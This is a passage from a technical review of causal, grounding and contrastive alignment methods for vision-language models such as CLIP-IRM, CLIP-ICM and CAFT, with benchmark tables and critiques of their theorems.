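| HINT | 54.8% | 64.2% |
| SCR | 56.1% | 64.3% |
| VisFIS | 57.6% | 68.8% |

With the usual features, the four methods changed accuracy by between −1.1 and +1.7 points. With corrected training, they added 1.6 to 6.3 points. Better features raised accuracy by 6.6 points even without a grounding method, which fits the earlier argument that models rely on context when their features lose part of the causal scene.

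There was no random-region control, but one comparison comes close. With complete features and objects still marked by position, VisFIS scored 66.4%, compared with 68.8% when the marking was accurate, and the other three methods also did worse. So in this setting it mattered which objects were marked. However, HINT reduced accuracy in a second, more powerful model, and correcting the training brought no consistent benefit on VQA-HAT, where people wrote the questions freely. The findings about random regions therefore apply to HINT and SCR as people had used them on VQA-CP, and don't show that grounding is useless.

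### Aligning parts without causal methods

A developer can also train a model to match image regions with phrases directly, without a causal graph, environments or interventions. *Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions* (Woo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with CAFT, a model that learns from images with long captions. CAFT splits each caption into pieces of one to three sentences. It divides each image into small patches that follow the edges of objects, then merges them step by step into larger segments.

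For each piece of text $t$, attention gathers the segments that seem relevant into one vector $v_t$. The part-level loss is

$$\ell_{\text{part}}=-\log\sigma\big(y\,(\tau\,\langle v_t,t\rangle+b)\big)$$

where $y$ is $+1$ if the text belongs to the image and $-1$ if it doesn't, $\langle v_t,t\rangle$ is the cosine similarity, $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\tau$ and $b$ are learned constants. A second loss of the same form compares the whole image with the whole caption. The part-level loss acts on a middle layer of the image encoder and the whole-image loss on the last, so the final representation builds on parts that the model has already matched with words.

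The task is retrieval, in which the model has to find the right caption for an image or the right image for a caption. Woo and colleagues trained several versions on the same three million images:

| Losses | Average retrieval accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whole image only | 72.5% |
| Whole image and parts, both at the last layer | 72.6% |
| Whole image at the last layer, caption pieces matched with the whole image at a middle layer | 73.4% |
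| Whole image at the last layer, parts at a middle layer | 78.1% |

The third row is a control. It keeps the extra training signal in the middle of the network but no longer matches text to regions, and most of the gain disappears.

There is also direct evidence of grounding. After training on 30 million pairs, none of which included outlines, CAFT could outline the object that a phrase refers to. On RefCOCO, a standard test, its average overlap with the true outline was 28.9%, against 19.8% for FLAIR, a model trained on the same data. This is a clear improvement, but the outlines are still rough. FLAIR also differs in design as well as in its losses, and there are no outlining scores for the versions in the table, so it is uncertain how much the part-level loss contributes to grounding. Woo and colleagues also didn't test whether the model still relies on scenery when scenery becomes misleading.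 Training on a caption that mentions a track teaches the model to find the track, which helps with retrieval but doesn't teach it to ignore the track when someone asks what the man is doing.

### A convincing test of a causal objective

To credit a causal objective with finding the evidence, an experimenter has to exclude the simpler explanation that it reduces overfitting. The starting point is the same model trained on the same data with and without the objective, with equal effort spent on tuning both and several runs of each. Three checks would then separate the explanations:

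| Check | If the objective finds the evidence | If it only reduces overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| Train with randomly chosen clips or regions | Most of the gain disappears | The gain remains |
| Remove the labelled evidence at test time | Accuracy falls more than it does for the ordinary model | Accuracy falls about as little as before |
| Weaken or reverse the link between scenery and answer | The advantage over ordinary training grows | The advantage need not grow |

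The third check should use several strengths of distribution shift, because a single complete reversal rewards methods that just avoid common answers. Researchers should tune hyperparameters on a validation set whose shift differs from the test set's. They should also test the same trained model on ordinary data, where a modest drop in performance would be acceptable. If a model outputs the moments it uses as evidence, measuring how much those moments overlap across different questions would show whether it always picks the same one.

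NExT-GQA already allows the first two checks for IGV. The third needs new material, because NExT-GQA's videos come from the ordinary NExT-QA test set, where scenery and answers are correlated in the usual way. Swapping clips would not separate a jump from the track visible behind it, so someone would have to edit the background or film people jumping in places where the training videos show them doing something else.

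## Does training on image-caption pairs already find causal features?

Suppose a video of a man jumping on a track is captioned "a man jumps". The caption doesn't mention the track, so there is no obvious reason for contrastive training to make the model encode it. Some researchers therefore argue that CLIP already partly learns causal features. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) make this argument most carefully in *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*.

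### What a picture and its caption share

In their model, a picture depends on semantic factors, such as shape, size and colour, and on details that no caption describes, such as camera noise. Captions may omit a semantic factor (selection bias) or sometimes give it a wrong value (perturbation bias). If a picture shows a large black cat and the caption is "a red cat", the caption omits the size and changes the colour, so the two share only the shape.

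Let $f$ be the image encoder, $g$ the text encoder and $H$ the entropy, a measure of how widely the representations spread out. Cai and colleagues study the loss

$$L=\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)-g(t)\|-\tfrac12\big[H(f(x))+H(g(t))\big]$$

The first term draws the picture $x$ and its caption $t$ together. The entropy terms stop the encoders from giving everything the same vector.

They prove that, with unlimited data and sufficiently flexible encoders, both representations at the minimum of this loss depend only on the factors that captions neither omit nor alter. The distance can reach zero only if the two vectors are equal for every pair. A text vector can't contain a factor that the caption omits, and an image vector can't predict a captioner's random mistake, so the encoders have to drop both kinds of factor. The entropy terms make them use all the remaining factors.

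If every caption describes the action and none describes the background, the ideal representation of a jump is the same on a track and on a beach. Someone could still guess the background from it, to the extent that jumps tend to happen on tracks, but editing the background would not change the representation.

The theorem requires the representation to have exactly as many dimensions as there are unaffected factors, because the entropy terms would reward the encoders for filling any spare dimensions with something else. Recovery is also only local. Small changes in a retained factor change the representation, but two very different scenes could still have the same representation.

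### Omission can help or harm

A classifier built on this ideal representation can't use the track to answer "race", but it also can't identify where the video begins, because the track is the evidence for that. More data with the same kind of caption would not help. Cai and colleagues therefore suggest detailed, consistent captions for general-purpose models, and selective captions when a developer knows which factors will change.

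They tested this in simulations with ten factors, using a practical contrastive loss. When the factors were independent, a small network could predict the described factors from the representation almost perfectly and the omitted ones hardly at all. When the factors depended on each other, some omitted ones became partly predictable. Describing more factors improved predictions on ordinary data, while omitting or altering suitable factors improved classification when two factors shifted at test time. They found a similar pattern with photographs of simple objects and template captions.

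The theorem assumes that all captions omit the same factors, but a web caption may or may not mention the track. In LAION-400M, which has 400 million image-text pairs, Cai and colleagues found that a given colour appears in 2.16% of captions on average, and a given type of image post-processing in about 0.01%. Two CLIP models trained on this set recognised animals and objects better than emotions and character traits. This fits the theory, although emotions may just be harder to see.

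The theorem also doesn't explain why CLIP models recognise polar bears less reliably on grass than on snow, as Wang and colleagues found with CounterAnimal. The InfoNCE loss suggests a reason. Apart from a constant, the ideal score for a picture and a caption is

$$\log\frac{P(t\mid x)}{P(t)}$$

If the caption depends only on the animal and the encoder always recognises it, the snow doesn't affect this score. But if the encoder sometimes confuses a polar bear with another pale animal, contrastive training favours using the snow, just as ERM favours using the background when the features lose part of the causal scene.

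### The case that CLIP comes close to IRM

*A Causal Marriage between VLM and IRM from Understanding to Reasoning* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that a modified contrastive loss is equivalent to IRM. When CLIP classifies a picture with prompts such as "a photo of a dog", its image encoder corresponds to IRM's representation $\Phi$, and the prompt vectors to the classifier $w$. Class words such as "dog" stand for causal factors, while context words such as "sketch" or "in the forest" stand for environments.

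The correspondence requires three conditions. First, the classes must match the vocabulary of class words. Second, the rest of the prompt must contain no class words. Third, the factors that pictures and captions share must split into a class part and an environment part, with context words depending only on the environment part. The first two are easy to satisfy with suitable prompts. The third can't be checked by looking at the prompts, because the shared factors are hidden.

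Let $\tilde t$ be the caption without its context words, and let $L$ be a loss like the one that Cai and colleagues study. The proposed objective is

$$\min_{f,g}\ L(f,g;\tilde t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad (f,g)\in\arg\min L(f,g;t)$$

Among the encoders that are optimal on full captions, the method chooses those that best match pictures with shortened captions. Chen and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to IRM, but one direction of the proof assumes that the classification loss can fall to zero in every environment. Under that assumption, the minimum average loss is also zero, and any model that reaches it has zero loss in each environment. ERM and IRM then have the same solutions on the training environments, so the equivalence gives no advantage over ERM.

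The constraint also works against the aim of dropping the background. By the paper's own theorem, encoders optimal on full captions keep everything that pictures and captions share, including any background the captions mention. Only the choice of prompts can then stop a classifier from using that background.

### CLIP-IRM and its results

The practical method, CLIP-IRM, gives a pretrained CLIP an extra stage of training:

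1. A language model extracts the main object and the background or style from each LAION-400M caption, to build the two vocabularies.
2. The developers delete the context words, so "an oil painting of a dog" becomes something like "a dog". If too little text remains, they use a simple class prompt.
3. They can also swap these shortened captions between pictures of the same class.
4. They train on the original and the shortened captions together, adding the two InfoNCE losses.

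In Cai and colleagues' terms, this is deliberate selection bias. It replaces the strict constraint with a weighted sum, so the proof doesn't cover it exactly.

Chen and colleagues test the full method on benchmarks that show the same classes in different styles or settings, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. They compare it with ordinary CLIP and with a version that uses the class names but doesn't swap captions across environments.

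| Benchmark | CLIP | Class names without swaps | Full CLIP-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 98.1% | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| VLCS | 75.1% | 81.1% | 83.3% |
| OfficeHome | 86.3% | 88.1% | 88.3% |
| NICO++ | 87.6% | 87.8% | 91.8% |
| DomainNet | 75.9% | 77.4% | 78.1% |
| Average | 84.6% | 86.4% | 88.0% |

About half of the average gain of 3.4 points comes from the class names alone. The environment information matters most on NICO++, where it adds four points. Conventional IRM, trained on the benchmarks' own images, averaged 71.6%, against 71.8% for ERM. Comparing conventional IRM with CLIP-IRM is unfair to conventional IRM, because CLIP-IRM starts from a model trained on far more data.

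The method also uses information about the tests. Its developers seeded the context vocabulary with the benchmarks' own style names, such as "clipart" and "quickdraw", and kept class words that resembled the benchmarks' classes. They knew what would change in the tests when they chose what to remove, as users of group DRO do when they label the spurious cue. Deleting random words from the captions would be a good control, since it would show how much of the gain depends on removing the context.

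CLIP-IRM helped much less as a starting point for prompt tuning, which adjusts the prompts using a few examples. Across five tuning methods, it raised accuracy on ten unfamiliar datasets by 0.2 to 0.6 points, calculated from the individual scores.

### A reward for reasoning steps

Chen and colleagues also use a version of CLIP-IRM to reward a model while it reasons about a picture. They train this version on mathematical diagrams, with class words such as "triangle" and "tangent" and context words such as "watermark" and "page number". Every eight tokens, they take the last 64 tokens of the model's reasoning, encode them as $h_k$ and compute

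$$r_k=\text{match}(x,h_k)-\alpha\,\text{context}_k+\beta\max_m\,\mathrm{sim}(v_m,h_k)$$

The first term measures how well the text matches the whole picture compared with other texts. The second penalises context words, and the third rewards similarity to the best-matching patch $v_m$. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weights. GRPO then trains the model on this reward and the usual reward for correct answers.

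They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and tested it on geometry problems like the training set and on other benchmarks, mostly in mathematics.

| Training | Geometry problems | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 39.4% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 51.4% | 57.2% |
| GRPO with the CLIP-IRM reward | 52.7% | 58.8% |
| The same, without deleting context words | 50.5% | 52.9% |
| The same, with a short list of class words | 46.8% | 48.7% |

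The full reward raises GRPO's scores by 1.3 and 1.6 points. In the last two rows, a less carefully built reward makes the model worse than GRPO alone and, on the other benchmarks, worse than no extra training.

The paper's claim that the reward transfers IRM's guarantees to reasoning is too strong, because the formula doesn't compare environments or require one policy to be optimal in all of them. The formula also leaves out the question, so a sentence about a triangle in the diagram can earn the reward whether or not the triangle matters. A video version could reward a model for mentioning the track when the question is about the man.

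### Captions with the same words in a different order

The theorem behind CLIP-IRM comes from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Understanding Hardness of Vision-Language Compositionality from A Token-level Causal Lens* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025). That paper also gives a reason not to rely on the theorem, by proving that a text encoder can minimise the loss and still fail to distinguish a caption from a version with words swapped, replaced or added.

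The first case uses a modified version of an ideal text encoder. The ideal encoder gives the same vector to "a white cat and a black dog play" and "a black dog and a white cat play", because both describe the same picture. The modified encoder also gives this vector to rearrangements that take the word at each position from one of the two sentences, such as "a white dog and a black cat play", which describes a different picture.

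The other cases are similar. "A horse on the grass" and "the grass under a horse" correctly share a vector, and the altered encoder also gives that vector to "the grass on a horse". When captions differ by an added word, it can confuse "flowers" with "no flowers". In each case, it still matches the correct captions with their pictures, so its loss stays at the minimum.

The construction works only if the misleading sentence almost never appears in training. If "a white dog and a black cat play" often captioned another picture, the encoder would have to match it with that picture, and confusing the two captions would raise the loss. ERM has a similar problem when the training data contains no jumps on tracks.

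The proof shows that such encoders exist but doesn't show that training finds them. As evidence that it does, Chen and colleagues measured how easily a classifier could separate correct captions from altered ones using CLIP's text vectors. On a scale that normally runs from 0 to 2, the separation was 0.98 to 1.06, and it rose to 1.84 to 1.91 after training with altered captions as negative examples. On the usual definition of this measure, a separation of about 1 means that the classifier was right about three quarters of the time, so CLIP's original text vectors contain a fair amount of information about the changes.

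Altering captions twice gave harder negative examples, which improved two existing training methods by 0.9 to 2.1 points on average with CC12M as the training set. This supports the explanation, because adding the missing sentences to the training data should remove the loophole.

The weakness hardly affects a prompt such as "a photo of a dog", which contains one class word. It matters more for the reasoning reward, since a line that swaps angles $A$ and $B$ could score almost as well as the correct one.

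### Projecting out the unstable factors

Song, Zhao and colleagues (2025) start *Learning Invariant Causal Mechanism from Vision-Language Models* from evidence that CLIP's image vectors do not transfer well between settings. They used wildlife photographs from cameras at four locations. A linear classifier on CLIP's vectors was 83.0% accurate when they trained it on photographs from the test location, but 60.2% accurate when they trained it on photographs from the other three.

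In their account, CLIP mixes invariant factors, which stay the same across environments, with variant factors, which change. Let $z$ contain both kinds. Suppose an ideal pair of encoders recovers $z$, and CLIP ranks texts by similarity to each picture in the same proportions as the ideal pair does. Each pair of texts then gives a linear equation linking CLIP's image vector to the ideal one. With enough different pairs, the equations determine

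$$f(x)=Az$$

for some invertible matrix $A$. A change in the background can therefore move every coordinate of CLIP's vector, but a linear projection can still recover the invariant factors. Song and colleagues take CLIP's strong performance as a sign that the condition holds. That is a weak inference, since a model could classify well without preserving every factor.

Their method, CLIP-ICM, has three steps:

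1. Make pairs that keep the invariant factors and change the others. For images, they use colour changes, greyscale and blur. For text, a captioning model describes each training image, and a language model edits the description.
2. Find a projection that keeps most of the information in the vectors but gives both members of each pair nearly the same result.
3. Project the image and prompt vectors, and choose the class with the most similar prompt.

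With $Z$ as the original vectors, $Z'$ as their altered versions and $B$ as the projection, the second step solves

$$\min_B\ \|Z-BB^{\top}Z\|^2+\lambda\,\|B^{\top}(Z-Z')\|^2,\qquad B^{\top}B=I$$

The projection keeps directions along which the vectors vary a lot but the alterations hardly move them. For example, with $\lambda=1$, a direction with a variation of 10 and a movement of 1 scores 9, so it ranks above one with a variation of 12 and a movement of 8, which scores 4.

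| Benchmark | CLIP with prompts | With projection | Linear classifier on CLIP | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 96.1% | 97.7% | 96.4% | 97.8% |
| VLCS | 82.4% | 86.2% | 78.7% | 86.6% |
| OfficeHome | 71.5% | 84.6% | 81.9% | 87.1% |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife) | 34.2% | 52.5% | 60.2% | 66.5% |
| DomainNet | 56.8% | 61.1% | 55.0% | 65.0% |
| Average | 68.2% | 76.4% | 74.4% | 80.6% |

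The gains are large for a method that leaves CLIP's parameters unchanged. With prompts, image pairs alone gave an average of 74.9% and text pairs alone 73.0%. The projection also raised accuracy on classes missing from its training data, from 65.0% to 70.3% averaged over the ten domains of OfficeHome and DomainNet.

It is less clear that the method isolates causal factors. The projection removes only what changes within the pairs, and a track behind a man is still there after the image is blurred or converted to greyscale. Greyscale also marks colour as unstable, although colour helps show whether a banana is ripe. The main results don't include a projection with $\lambda=0$, which would show how much of the gain comes from reducing the number of dimensions alone.

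The two sets of results also have different baselines. Ordinary CLIP scores 82.4% on VLCS here, well above the 75.1% that Chen and colleagues report for it and almost as high as CLIP-IRM's 83.3%. Different models and prompts may explain the gap between the baselines, but the higher baseline makes CLIP-IRM's largest gain, 8.2 points on VLCS, less impressive.

### What pictures and words don't share

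In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) doubt that vision and language representations will ever fully match, because pictures and words carry different information. For example, the caption "green" doesn't give the exact shade, and no adapter (the part that translates image vectors for a language model) can restore lost information. They therefore argue against a strong form of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that well-trained models converge to equivalent representations even if they learn from different kinds of data.

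Their first test compares the similarity a vision model gives two pictures with the similarity a text model gives their captions. For one pair, the scores were 0.96 for the pictures and 0.44 for the captions. For another, whose captions were both about small birds, the scores were −0.06 for the pictures and 0.97 for the captions. Over a large photograph collection, the typical disagreement between the vision model and the text model was 3.3 times that between two text models. For CLIP's image and text encoders, the ratio was 2.9.

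However, the same measure gives 10.9 for CLIP's image encoder against another vision model. Two models of the same modality can therefore differ more than a vision model and a text model do. The measure evidently depends on how each model spreads out its vectors as well as on the information the model contains.

The second test uses 15,455 analogies, such as Paris is to France as London is to the UK. The researchers represented each concept in a vision model by averaging its vectors for several pictures. Given three of the concepts, text models ranked the fourth in their top ten more than 75% of the time, and vision models less than 45%. Gideoni and colleagues conclude that no linear map can match the concepts in the two kinds of model. But their theorem rules out only an exact linear map from text to vision, because such a map must preserve every analogy in the space it starts from, and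 some analogies hold only in text. It doesn't rule out a map from vision to text, the direction adapters use, because a linear map can create an analogy that its starting space lacks.

In the third, more direct test, Gideoni and colleagues removed all examples of certain concepts, such as pizza, from the image-text training data. They combined vision models that could already recognise these concepts with language models that already knew the words, then measured how often the combined model named the concepts.

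| Model | Concepts left out | Full training data |
|---|---|---|
| Small retrieval model | 3.8% | 81.0% |
| Small captioning model | 1.2% | 84.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B, with a vision encoder trained without text | 21.5% | 87.3% |

The combined models clearly don't connect a familiar sight with a familiar word by themselves. Lost visual information can't be the main reason, because the same components succeed once training includes the concepts. One model trained without any images labelled as pizza described a pizza as a large, round pie with a crust. The language model had received the necessary visual information but had not learned to use the word "pizza" for it.

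Finally, Gideoni and colleagues trained 37 versions of LLaVA with different vision encoders. Those whose image representations were closer to the language model's tended to do better on four benchmarks of common failures, such as miscounting the legs of a three-legged chicken. On two reasoning benchmarks, the correlation was close to zero. This suggests that a closer match helps on some tasks, but the encoders also differ in how they were trained. Gideoni and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that improving the match reduces the failures.

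### Why the results disagree

The results conflict most sharply over whether the representation keeps the background. Cai and colleagues prove that it drops whatever captions omit, whereas Song and colleagues derive a representation that contains every factor. The two papers make different assumptions about CLIP: Cai and colleagues give the encoders no spare dimensions and require the image and caption vectors in each pair to be identical, while Song and colleagues assume that CLIP matches an ideal encoder that has already recovered every factor.

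Real CLIP models fit neither assumption well. Chen and colleagues note in the token-level paper that the vectors of a picture and its caption stay a fairly constant distance apart. The models therefore don't reach the minimum in the theorem. InfoNCE compares similarities and doesn't require the vectors to be equal, so an image vector can record the background in directions that don't affect its similarity to any caption. A classifier trained later on the image vectors can still detect the background.

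The papers also disagree about the loss. Both papers by Chen and colleagues treat InfoNCE with unlimited data as having the same minimisers as the simplified loss, and conclude that CLIP recovers the shared factors up to an invertible transformation. Cai and colleagues deny that the two losses always have the same minimisers, and prove only local recovery. The claimed equivalence with IRM relies on both of Chen and colleagues' stronger claims.

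Cai et al. and Gideoni et al. agree that captions leave things out, but they draw different conclusions because they have different uses in mind. The omissions can help a classifier that must cope with new backgrounds, but they can be a failure in a model that must answer any question about a picture.

Even the ideal theorem is about factors that pictures and captions share, which need not be causal. If captions regularly mention the track, keeping it helps contrastive training match pictures to captions, however misleading it is about what the man is doing. Captioners don't know which question someone will ask later, so the choice between the causal scene and the complement has to wait until the model receives the question.
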